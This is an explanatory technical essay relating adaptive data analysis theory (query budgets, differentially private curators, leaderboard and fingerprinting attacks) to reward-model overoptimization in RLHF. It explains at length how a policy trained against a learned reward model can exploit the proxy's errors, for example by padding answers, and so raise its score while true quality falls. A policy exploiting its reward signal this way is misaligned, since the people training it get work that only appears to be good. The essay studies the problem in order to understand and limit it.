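# Query counts and gradient access in training against a learned reward model

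## What are an adaptive analyst and a learned reward model?

Adaptive data analysis, a field on the border of statistics and theoretical computer science, studies how many questions an analyst can ask of one dataset, choosing each in light of earlier answers, before the answers stop holding beyond that dataset. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of fine-tuning language models. Developers collect human judgements of a model's responses, train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This training queries the reward model repeatedly, and each change to the language model depends on earlier scores. This resembles an analyst repeatedly querying one dataset, so results from adaptive data analysis may be relevant to RLHF.

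### The analyst, the curator and the sample

The standard model comes from *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). The population is an unknown probability distribution over possible data points, and the sample is n independent draws from that distribution. The analyst is whoever or whatever chooses the questions, such as a statistician, a team in a machine-learning competition, or a program. Only the curator, a procedure the paper calls an "oracle", has access to the sample. The analyst sends each question to the curator, which returns an answer.

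In a statistical query, the analyst chooses a function φ that gives every data point a value between 0 and 1, and asks for the mean of φ over the population. For example, to find the share of patients with high blood pressure, the analyst sets φ to 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. To find a classifier's accuracy, the analyst sets φ to 1 on the points that the classifier labels correctly and 0 on the rest. Correlations and error rates fit the same form, and most standard analyses can run on statistical queries alone.

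No curator can compute the population mean, because it has only the sample. The simplest curator returns the sample mean and hopes that the two are close. For a function that the analyst settles on before anyone draws the sample, they are. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook result, bounds the chance that the sample mean misses the population mean by τ or more:

2 · exp(−2τ²n)

With n = 10,000 and τ = 0.03, this is about 3 in 100 million. If an analyst wrote down ten thousand queries beforehand, the chance that any answer would be off by more than 0.03 would therefore be about 0.03%.

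The inequality requires φ to be chosen beforehand. An adaptive analyst picks φ after seeing earlier answers. Those answers depend on the sample, so φ does too, and the inequality no longer covers it.

### Good scores on random labels

Suppose the labels in a dataset are coin flips, independent of the features. An analyst asks the curator of a holdout set, which is data kept aside for testing, how each feature correlates with the label on that set. Every correlation is zero in the population, but the values measured on n points scatter around zero by roughly 1/√n. The analyst keeps the features with the larger correlations, positive or negative, flips the sign of the negative ones, and combines them by majority vote. Each feature matches the labels in this holdout set slightly more often than chance, and these small agreements add up. The combined classifier therefore looks accurate on the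 holdout set but is right only half the time on other data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated almost exactly this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 labelled points and split them at random into a training half and a holdout half of n = 10,000 each. Every point had 10,000 attributes, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and a random label of +1 or −1. The simulated analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label on both halves. It kept an attribute only if the two correlations had the same sign and both exceeded 1/√n in size, which is one standard deviation for a correlation that arises by chance. It then took the k remaining attributes with the largest training correlations and predicted the label by a vote among them.

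No classifier can do better than 50% on such a population. With k = 500, the analyst's classifier scored over 63% on both the training half and the holdout half. The standard deviation across 100 runs was below half a percentage point, so one unusual draw doesn't explain the result. For a classifier chosen in advance, Hoeffding's bound puts the chance of an error of at least 13 percentage points on 10,000 data points below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

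A rough calculation, separate from the paper's simulation, gives the same number. About 5% of the 10,000 attributes, or 500, pass the filter by luck. Their holdout correlations average about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015. Summed over 500 attributes, these correlations shift the vote towards the correct holdout label by about 7.6 on average, while the vote's standard deviation is √500, or about 22.4. If the vote is approximately normal, it picks the correct label 63% of the time.

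For a given k, the analyst made 10,001 queries to the holdout set (up to some rescaling). Only the last query, for the accuracy of the finished classifier, depended on earlier answers, so one adaptive step was enough to produce this result. Cross-validation and the bootstrap, two common ways of re-using data for testing, would not have helped, because both would still use the same data to choose the attributes and to judge the classifier.

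An appendix to *Preserving Statistical Validity* solves a simple version exactly. The analyst asks for the sign of the mean of each of d attributes, all of them pure noise, and combines the signs into one linear model. The model's true value is zero, but Dwork and colleagues show that its expected value on a sample of n data points is √(2/π) · √(d/n). The false score grows with the square root of the number of queries and is already large, at about 0.8, when there are as many queries as data points. More sophisticated curators can raise the query budget, the number of adaptive queries for which a theorem guarantees accurate answers, well beyond what exact sample means allow.

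The curator in the simulation's second arm was a reusable holdout, a test set that the analyst can consult only through a procedure that limits what each answer reveals. The procedure, Thresholdout, compares a query's mean on the training set with its mean on the holdout set. If they agree to within a threshold, it returns the training mean, and the analyst learns little beyond the fact that they agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout mean plus random noise. Under Thresholdout the same analyst no longer overfitted the holdout set, and the accuracy it saw was off by at most about 0.04, the threshold in use. Dwork and colleagues also planted a weak real signal in 20 attributes, shifting their means by 0.06 in the direction of the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. A vote of only those 20 attributes would be right about 61% of the time, by the same kind of calculation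 as above, so the spurious accuracy in the first experiment was higher than the genuine accuracy available in the second. The threshold and noise settings fell outside the range that the proof covers, so the experiment illustrates the method but does not test the theorem.

Thresholdout's formal guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much the distribution of a procedure's output can change when one data point changes. This limit still holds after post-processing, which is any computation on the released answers that does not use the sample again. The proofs assume nothing about how the analyst thinks or how hard it tries to overfit, but they do assume that everything it learns about the sample passes through the curator.

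It is less clear how much this happens with real analysts. *Preserving Statistical Validity* cites Kaggle competitions, where teams repeatedly submit models against one hidden test set, as clear evidence of overfitting through reuse. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* later compared public rankings with final rankings on unused data in over one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This larger study is better evidence of what competitors usually do. The random-labels example shows what an unlucky or determined analyst can do when there is no real signal to find and there are as many attributes as data points, and the theorems have to cover that case too.

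The analyst can also be a machine. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study AI agents that propose changes to a system, test them on a fixed benchmark and keep the winners. In their experiments, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification pipeline in each of 200 rounds. With the worst of the existing methods for accepting changes, 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement on held-out data. They trace such errors to three causes. Picking the best of several candidates favours lucky ones, and testing over many rounds gives more chances for a mistake. Both would happen even with fresh data every round. The third cause, adaptive dependence, arises only when data is reused, because earlier results on the same data shape later candidates. Their own method returned only the accept-or-reject decision to the proposer,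 counted each decision against an overall error allowance, and accepted no false improvements in these runs.

### Training against a learned score

Most descriptions of RLHF follow the pipeline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the pipeline's main components as canonical, alongside newer methods that learn from preferences directly.

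Training a learned reward model begins with comparisons between responses. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations. They then showed hired labellers four to nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The reward-model dataset had about 33,000 training prompts.

Developers turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a model in which each item has a hidden strength, and the probability that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If r is the logarithm of the strength, this probability is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Item i has a 50% chance of winning when rᵢ − rⱼ is 0, a 73% chance when it is 1, and an 88% chance when it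 is 2.

The reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). Training adjusts its parameters to make the human choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the labeller preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

which is small when the preferred response has the clearly higher score and large when the order is wrong. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

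The resulting score predicts human preferences only roughly. In a cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labellers who had contributed to their training data, and 69.6% of those of other labellers. The training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so some of the error reflects human disagreement rather than poor fitting.

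After training the reward model, developers freeze it and use it to train the policy, the generative model they want to improve. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, and the reward model scores it. Each scoring counts as one reward evaluation. A policy-gradient algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make responses with better-than-expected scores more likely, and the process repeats with new responses from the updated policy. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a newer one, group relative policy optimization, which scores several responses to the same prompt to estimate how good each one is. Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the improved policy, fit a new reward model and start again, though most of the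 InstructGPT comparisons came from models with only supervised training.

Training usually penalizes the policy for moving too far from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) from each score, where π is the current policy's probability for the response, π₀ is the starting policy's probability, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of that log ratio over the current policy's responses is the KL divergence. It measures how far the policy has moved, in units called nats, and is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

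Best-of-n sampling uses the same reward model without training the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. (This n is the number of responses and is unrelated to the sample size n above.) The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for a thousand responses and about 10 nats for sixty thousand.

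Both methods raise the proxy reward, which is the learned score. Developers care about the gold reward, the judgement that this score is meant to approximate. Human judgement is expensive to collect in bulk, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced it with a large reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They used that model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of them. Optimizing against a proxy raised both rewards at first. With further optimization, the proxy reward kept rising but the gold reward fell, which is called overoptimization.

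A falling gold reward resembles the classifier that scored 63% on coin flips, but the resemblance alone leaves two questions open. The first is whether a training run makes more reward evaluations than the number of adaptive queries the theorems cover, given the size of the dataset. The second is whether direct access to the reward model bypasses the curator, who answers every query in the analyst model, and so removes the guarantees. A developer who trains a policy commonly has the whole reward model and can compute the gradient of its score or read the weights fitted to the comparisons.

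## Which part of reward training corresponds to which part of the analyst model?

It makes sense to compare the number of reward evaluations with a query budget only once it is clear what counts as the sample in reward training. Reward training uses two datasets, the comparisons behind the reward model and the prompts on which developers then train the policy. Each is a sample of something larger, and training is also meant to serve human judgement. Reward training can therefore be matched to the analyst model in three ways.

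| | Population | Sample | One query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts as the sample | All prompts that users might send | The training prompts | The policy's mean proxy reward |
| Comparisons as the sample | All comparisons that labellers might make | The comparisons behind the reward model | The proxy reward of one response |
| Human judgement as the population | All judgements that people might make | The judgements in the preference data | The average human judgement of one response |

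### Training prompts as the sample

For a policy π and a prompt x, let φ(x) be the mean proxy reward of π's responses to x, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training is meant to raise the average of φ over the training prompts. The average of φ over the population of prompts is the policy's expected proxy reward on new prompts. The function φ is a statistical query in the exact sense, and each policy update produces a new, adaptive query.

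Reward training has no counterpart to the curator, who gives the analyst only an average. A training loop reads every prompt and receives a separate score for every response, so theorems about curators don't apply directly. Another way to get a guarantee is to limit the set of functions instead of the access. Dwork and colleagues point out that if a sample is large enough for every function in some class to generalize, it doesn't matter whether the analyst chooses among them adaptively.

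Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took this route for training in which a program, such as a unit test or an answer checker, replaces the reward model. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in their class earns at least its average reward on the training prompts minus

Δ · (1 + 1/√k) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

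Here m is the number of training prompts, k the number of responses sampled per prompt, Δ the range of the reward, and C the number of bits needed to describe how the policy's parameters differ from the base model's. The number of reward evaluations doesn't appear in the bound. As an illustration with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose there are 10,000 prompts, many responses to each, rewards between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05. A change of 100 bits then loosens the bound by 0.06, and one of 1,000 bits by 0.19. A change of a million bits loosens it by 5.9, which makes it useless. Zhu, Alur and Kang therefore compressed the changes heavily, in some cases to a handful of trainable numbers. Their guaranteed accuracies were within 6–11% of those the fine-tuned models reached in mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries.

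Their proof requires a fixed, deterministic and bounded reward. A frozen reward model with clipped scores meets those conditions, so the same argument should work for it. But the result would only show that the policy earns nearly the same proxy reward on new prompts as on the training prompts. If the policy has learned to pad its answers because the reward model overrates length, it will pad them on new prompts too and score about as well. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, also treat the prompts as the sample. They bound the loss from having only n prompts by a term of order 1/√n, using the stability of the training algorithm when one prompt changes. They assume that true rewards are available during training, so their bound does not include the error of a learned proxy.

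Treating prompts as the sample is thus the closest fit to the theory, but it misses overoptimization.

### Preference comparisons as the sample

The proxy's errors come from the comparisons it was trained on, so those comparisons are a more interesting choice of sample. A data point z is now a comparison in which a labeller preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻, where a "response" includes its prompt. Each time the proxy scores a response y, that should count as a query. In the analyst model, though, an answer is exactly or approximately the sample mean of a function the analyst picked, and a reward model's score need not have that form.

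A kernel reward model does. Let K(y, y′) be a kernel, a measure of how similar two responses are, with values between 0 and 1. Give each comparison the weight

w(y, z) = K(y, y⁺) − K(y, y⁻)

which lies between −1 and 1, and define the score of y as the average weight over the n comparisons in the sample S:

r_S(y) = (1/n) · [w(y, z₁) + … + w(y, zₙ)]

A response scores highly if it resembles the responses that labellers preferred more closely than it resembles the ones they rejected. This teaching example is much cruder than the reward models developers use, but the correspondence is exact. Choosing a response y means choosing the function φ(z) = (1 + w(y, z))/2, which has values between 0 and 1, and the score is twice the sample mean of φ, minus 1. The kernel reward model is therefore the simplest curator from the previous section, the one that returns exact sample means. Its gradient with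 respect to y is an average of gradients of w, so the gradient also consists of sample means. Publishing the whole model is equivalent to answering every such query at once.

The true answer to the query is the infinite-data score, r_∞(y), which is the mean of w(y, z) over all comparisons that labellers might make. For a response chosen before anyone collects the data, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that r_S(y) differs from r_∞(y) by τ or more at 2 · exp(−τ²n/2). With τ = 0.03 and n = 90,000 comparisons, the size of the largest training set in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the bound is about 5 in 10¹⁸. A policy in training is an adaptive analyst, so the inequality no longer applies and the number of evaluations starts to matter.

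How much it matters if a policy goes over the query budget depends on w. The query-budget theorems cover every bounded function, but the scores from many standard kernels form a much narrower class. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is an inner product, K(y, y′) = ⟨ψ(y), ψ(y′)⟩, where each vector ψ(y) has length 1. The score of a response y is then the inner product of ψ(y) with the average of ψ(y⁺) − ψ(y⁻) over the sample. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no score can be off by more than the length of the error in that average, however many adaptive evaluations the policy makes. The root-mean-square length of this error is at most √(2/n), or about 0.005 for 90,000 comparisons. Because a query budget is a worst-case limit, going over it doesn't by itself show that the scores have gone wrong.

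### Why a neural reward model is different

Nothing like this identity holds for a neural reward model. Training adjusts all the parameters to fit all the comparisons together, so the effect of one comparison on the score of y depends on all the others. This is true even of kernel regression, which is much closer to the example above, because it multiplies each comparison's contribution by a coefficient computed from the entire sample. The score may still look like a sum over comparisons, but the function being summed depends on the sample before the analyst makes any query.

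There is also no general limit on how much one comparison can change a reward model's scores, whereas in the kernel model swapping one comparison for another changes any score by at most 2/n. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to comparisons among three possible responses. The first response has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0. The dataset compares the first with the second a thousand times, but the first with the third only once. The first response wins that single comparison with probability 0.73, and the best-fitting score for the third is then minus infinity. If the third response wins instead, which has probability 0.27, its best-fitting score is plus infinity, and a policy trained on these scores converges to it even though its true reward is 0.

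On the same data, a kernel that counts only identical responses as similar would score the first response at about 0.46 and the second at about −0.46. The third would score plus or minus 0.001, depending on how the single comparison went, so the policy would pick the right response every time.

Real reward models give finite scores because developers stop training early, often after one pass through the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao propose gradually replacing the hard labels with the model's predicted probabilities, which makes rare comparisons count for less. The problem also occurs outside their example. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single comparison involving a poor response can mislead many preference-optimization methods, even when the data covers the good responses well. It also proves that keeping the policy close to its starting point is not enough to prevent this.

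For neural reward models, then, treating comparisons as the sample is an analogy. Nobody has a formula that shows whether a budget derived for sample means is too generous or too strict for these models. It might be too generous because one comparison can have a large effect, or too strict because a trained network may be as well-behaved as the Gaussian kernel on the responses that a policy tries.

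### What more comparisons would not fix

Even for the kernel model, where the theory applies exactly, a query budget controls only part of the error. Write g(y) for the gold reward, on the same scale as the score. Then

r_S(y) − g(y) = [r_S(y) − r_∞(y)] + [r_∞(y) − g(y)]

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as developers collect more comparisons. A query budget limits only this bracket. The size of the second bracket does not depend on the number of comparisons.

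The second bracket can matter even in a simple case. Suppose response A appears in 30% of all comparisons and wins 60% of them, while response B appears in 5% and wins 90% against the same mix of rivals. With the kernel that counts only identical responses as similar, A's infinite-data score is 0.30 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.06, and B's is 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.04. A scores higher even with unlimited data, because the score depends on how common a response is as well as how good it is. A coarser kernel creates another problem. If it treats a correct proof and a plausible wrong one as the same, they will get the same score at any sample size.

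Given enough data, a Bradley-Terry model would rank A and B correctly if human choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If they don't, a different error appears. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that, even with infinite data, the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy generated the responses that labellers compared, so collecting more comparisons from the old policy would not correct the error. Labels can also differ from what people want, for instance when labellers choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. Gao and colleagues list this as a separate source of overoptimization that their experiments leave out.

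Rare responses are also a problem. If responses like y occur in one comparison in a million, the kernel's infinite-data score for y is within about one millionth of zero, so knowing that score to within 0.03 doesn't help predict whether people would like y. Dividing by the total similarity would put rare and common responses on the same scale, but a rare response's score would then depend on a few comparisons, and a single one could reverse it.

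The same problem affects any guarantee about average error, including a good result on held-out comparisons. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, split the total error into a sampling error from using finitely many prompts and responses, a "reward shift" error from the learned reward, and an error from the way developers commonly clip the KL penalty. More prompts and responses reduce the sampling error but not the reward shift. They bound the reward shift by

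C · √L

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution of its training responses. The coverage coefficient C is the root mean square, over that same distribution, of how many times more often the trained policy produces a response than the training distribution does.

For example, suppose that a reward model is perfect except on a set of responses that make up one millionth of its training distribution, where it gives the maximum score of 1 to responses worth 0. Its root-mean-square error √L is 0.001, which looks excellent, and a test on 10,000 responses would miss the faulty set 99 times out of 100. If training then leads the policy to produce only responses from this set, it produces them a million times more often than the training distribution does, so C is 1,000 and the bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The actual error is also 1, so the bound can't be improved in this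 case. The policy's KL divergence from the training distribution is about 14 nats, compared with about 10 for choosing the best of 60,000 responses.

It is hard to say how much of the error in practice comes from each bracket. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and that more comparisons beyond that raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Four passes over the same data made no difference to the gold reward, while one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. Lower sampling error presumably explains some of that improvement, although a larger dataset also contains more of the rare responses. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models led to less overoptimization with the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, so dataset size isn't the only factor.

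### Human judgement as the population

Developers would most like to bound the distance to the gold reward, which suggests treating human judgement itself as the population. Each data point is then a person, φ(person) is that person's rating of response y between 0 and 1, and the population mean of φ is the gold reward of y. The reward model takes the role of the curator and answers queries in place of people. This matches the purpose of a reward model, which, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, removes the need to ask humans about every response the policy generates.

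A curator must be able to evaluate the analyst's function on every data point in its sample. To find the share of patients with high blood pressure, for example, it needs records that include blood pressure. But preference data contains labellers' opinions only of the responses they saw, not of a response the policy wrote months later. The reward model has to extrapolate, so it can be badly wrong on the first query, before any adaptivity. The theorems explain when answers that are accurate on the sample are also accurate for the population, but here the sample doesn't provide an accurate answer in the first place.

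A real sample from this population would be a panel of raters for each response. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one response's average rating to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 185 randomly chosen raters. That is affordable for a final evaluation but not for every response in a training run. This setup describes what developers want from a reward model, but the query-budget theorems don't help with it.

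### Who has drawn the connection

The most explicit published link between reward training and adaptive data analysis is a sentence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). Liu, Shi and Sun note that optimizing a policy changes which responses it generates, so the reward model has to score responses that were rare or absent in its training data. They write that this shift "resembles feedback loops in adaptive data analysis", as well as problems in off-policy decision-making and selective inference, but they don't develop the comparison.

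In adaptive data analysis, the population stays fixed while the queries change. Similarly, a policy that starts to write unusual responses sends unusual queries to the reward model but doesn't change the population of comparisons. Unusual queries are a separate problem from the number of queries, and a query budget addresses only the number.

Gao and colleagues connect the two subjects through Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They describe overfitting as the special case in which the proxy is a score on a finite set of samples. On this view, adaptive overfitting is one of several ways a proxy can fail, and they argue that it can't explain everything they observed. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward then also selects for noise, so the gold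 reward falls short of what the proxy predicts. If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 above average in gold reward. But under these assumptions the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does. In their experiments it eventually fell, so either the noise had a different form or something else was wrong. They mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. The coin-flip simulation is consistent with this, since the classifier's true accuracy never got worse.

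Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization more sharply. He argues that in overfitting, performance improves on the training data and gets worse on held-out data, while the task stays the same. In overoptimization, the policy gets better at earning proxy reward, but the proxy was never quite the right target. In *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject, he adds that the proxy score improves on validation data too, and concludes that overoptimization "isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem". Other papers use the terms more loosely. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes policies that "overfit to the reward function", and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) attributes the problem partly to reward models that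 overfit like any other model learned from data.

Lambert is right if the prompts are the sample, since a policy that exploits the reward model will usually do so on new prompts too. His distinction is too sharp if the comparisons are the sample, because a different draw of comparisons would have produced a different reward model, and a policy can exploit the peculiarities of the one it was trained against. Lambert's own list of error sources, taken from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, includes the reward model overfitting its training set.

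He also describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of preference data in half and trained a separate 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of the reward models and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the model used for training stopped carrying over to the other. Assuming a random split, both halves came from the same population, so the gap is an ordinary generalization problem that reflects which comparisons ended up in which half, plus some randomness in training. The experiment can't detect errors that the two reward models have in common, such as a bias toward long answers that labellers in both halves shared.

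None of these works compares the number of reward evaluations in a training run with a query budget. The 2026 generalization bounds for this kind of training don't either. They rely on compression, stability, or how far the policy has moved from the reward model's training data.

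## How many adaptive queries do the theorems allow?

The query budget depends on how the curator answers. With n data points and an allowed error of α, a curator that uses fresh data for each query, or returns exact sample means, can answer on the order of nα² adaptive queries. A curator that adds a suitable amount of random noise can answer on the order of n²α⁴, the square of the first number. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.1, these expressions give 1,000 and 1,000,000, but they omit constant and logarithmic factors that can change the result a thousandfold.

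### Fresh data and exact sample means

The safest curator never uses a data point twice. It splits the sample into k parts and answers each query from a new part. The analyst has learned nothing about that part when it chooses the query, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. To keep all k answers within α with probability 1 − β, each part needs ln(2k/β)/(2α²) points, and the budget is therefore

k = 2nα² / ln(2k/β)

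For α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this comes to 28 queries from 10,000 data points and about 220 from 100,000.

Returning exact means over the whole sample does no better in the worst case, where, as Bassily, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis*, put it, n must be at least k/α². An attack on competition leaderboards shows why. Suppose a competition scores each submission by its accuracy on n hidden labels, each of which is 0 or 1. The attacker ignores the data and submits k sets of random guesses. It reverses every set that scored below 50%, then submits the majority vote of all of them. As in the coin-flip simulation, the vote adds up many small lucky advantages, here about 0.4/√n per set on average. As long as k is well below n, the final score is roughly

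1/2 + (1/π) · √(k/n)

With n = 10,000, a thousand submissions produce a score of about 60%, and ten thousand produce about 79%, while accuracy on any other data is still 50%. Setting the false gain equal to α gives k = π²nα², so exact sample means can fail after on the order of nα² queries.

### Why noise helps

Now suppose the competition adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to each score. The true score of a random guess on 10,000 labels varies by only half a point, so a reported score above 50% is very weak evidence that the guess was lucky. With 10,000 submissions, the attacker now reaches about 53% instead of 79%. An honest competitor still learns their accuracy to within about 5 points.

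More generally, if the noise has standard deviation σ much larger than 1/√n, the attack produces a false gain of about √k/(2πnσ). The noise adds an error of size σ, so a curator that wants a total error near α can set σ close to α. The attack then needs about 4π²n²α⁴ queries to reach a false gain of α. This is a rough calculation for one attack, not a bound that holds for all attacks, as a theorem would require.

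The proofs use differential privacy. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one data point and any set O of possible outputs,

P[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

When ε and δ are small, nobody can tell from the output whether a particular data point was in the sample.

The curator can make a single answer private by adding noise to it. Changing one data point moves a sample mean by at most 1/n. If the noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero at a scale b, that change alters the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^(1/(nb)). The answer is therefore private with ε = 1/(nb) and δ = 0. With a million data points and b = 0.01, ε is 0.0001.

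The next step is to add up the privacy loss over k answers. The simplest bound is kε, which assumes that every answer leaks information in the same direction. Because the noise is random, the leaks partly cancel, and a better bound, which Dwork and colleagues use in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, is

√(2k ln(1/δ)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

For 10,000 answers with ε = 0.0001 each and δ = 10⁻⁶, the simple bound gives a total ε of 1 and the better one gives 0.053. The better bound grows with √k instead of k, which is why the query budget is larger. Both bounds hold even if the analyst chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. Choosing a query from those answers is post-processing, so the choice is private too, whatever method the analyst uses.

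The last step derives accuracy on the population from privacy. The analyst and curator together can be treated as one private procedure that reads the sample and outputs a query φ. Because the procedure is private, replacing a data point x in the sample with a fresh draw barely changes the distribution of φ. After the replacement, φ does not depend on x, so x is a new draw from the population, and the expected value of φ(x) is the expected population mean of φ. Without the replacement, the expected value of φ(x) can be larger by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. The same holds for every point in the sample, so the expected sample mean of φ exceeds its expected population mean by at most about ε + δ. Applying the argument to 1 − φ bounds the error in the other direction.

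This only controls one query on average, but an analyst needs all k answers to be right. Bassily and colleagues solve this with an imaginary "monitor" that takes the whole exchange and selects the query with the least accurate answer. The monitor has access to the population, but its choice depends on the sample only through the curator's answers, so the choice is also post-processing. The selected query must therefore have similar means on the sample and the population, so even the worst answer is probably close to correct. To make this nearly certain, their curator divides the sample into a few subsamples and discards one whenever it detects a wrong answer.

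Combining these steps gives the number of queries allowed. Adding noise of size α causes a privacy loss of about 1/(nα) per answer, or √k/(nα) over k answers. The last step requires the total loss to be no more than about α, so k can be at most about n²α⁴. Dwork and colleagues had earlier proved a guarantee for slightly fewer queries, of order n²α⁵. The result of Bassily and colleagues also covers statistics other than means, as long as changing one data point moves them by at most 1/n, a condition that a neural reward model's score isn't guaranteed to meet.

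The omitted constants are large. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, derived a bound for normally distributed noise with every constant included. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, their bound allows only 6 queries for 10,000 data points, fewer than the 28 that fresh data would allow. It allows about 930 for 100,000 points, compared with 220 for fresh data, and about 78,000 for a million points, compared with 1,790. Adding noise therefore allows more queries than fresh data when the sample is large, but far fewer than the 100 million that n²α⁴ alone would give for a million points.

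### Exponential budgets

Some curators can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with n. One of them models the population by keeping a weight for every possible data point. For each query, it checks, with some noise, whether the model's answer agrees with the sample mean. If they agree, it returns the model's answer, which reveals almost nothing about the sample. Otherwise, it returns a noisy sample mean and corrects the weights. Each correction brings the model closer to the sample. If X is the set of possible data points, the model needs at most about log|X|/α² corrections before it answers every query well.

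Only the corrections use up much privacy, so they take the place of k in the calculation above. The sample size that Bassily and colleagues prove sufficient is, apart from logarithmic factors,

√(log|X|) · log k / α³

The number of queries appears only inside a logarithm, so k can be as large as roughly exp(nα³/√(log|X|)). But computing time is a problem, because data points of d bits require storing and updating 2^d weights. A comparison between two short paragraphs of text might take 10,000 bits, and no computer could hold 2^10,000 weights.

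Dwork and colleagues also give a fast method for queries asked in rounds, where each round's queries depend only on answers from earlier rounds. It can handle exponentially many queries in total, but only about nα²/log k rounds. Policy training that scores a large batch of responses before each update has this structure, with one round per update.

### What no efficient curator can do

Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no algorithm can achieve the exponential budget in reasonable computing time against a worst-case analyst. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that, under that assumption, no efficient curator can accurately answer slightly more than n³ queries from such an analyst. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to a constant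 times n², which matches the noisy curator's budget in its dependence on n.

The analyst works out which data points the curator holds, then asks a question on which those points are misleading. To identify the points, it uses a fingerprinting code, a tool invented to catch film pirates. A distributor gives each customer a copy with a different pattern of marks. Even if several customers mix their copies to hide the source, the distributor can trace the result to at least one of them. In the attack, the possible data points are the customers, the points in the sample are the pirates, and each query gives every possible point a mark of 0 or 1. If all the points in the sample have a 1, a curator that can see only those marks has to answer close to 1. Over many queries, the answers reveal which points are in the sample.

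Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about n² queries to identify one of the n data points. It then leaves that point out of later queries and starts again, so finding nearly all the points takes about n³ queries. By that stage the curator is answering from the few points not yet identified, and its answers become inaccurate. Steinke and Ullman reduce the total to about n² queries with an interactive code, which lets the analyst keep its evidence about the remaining points after each discovery.

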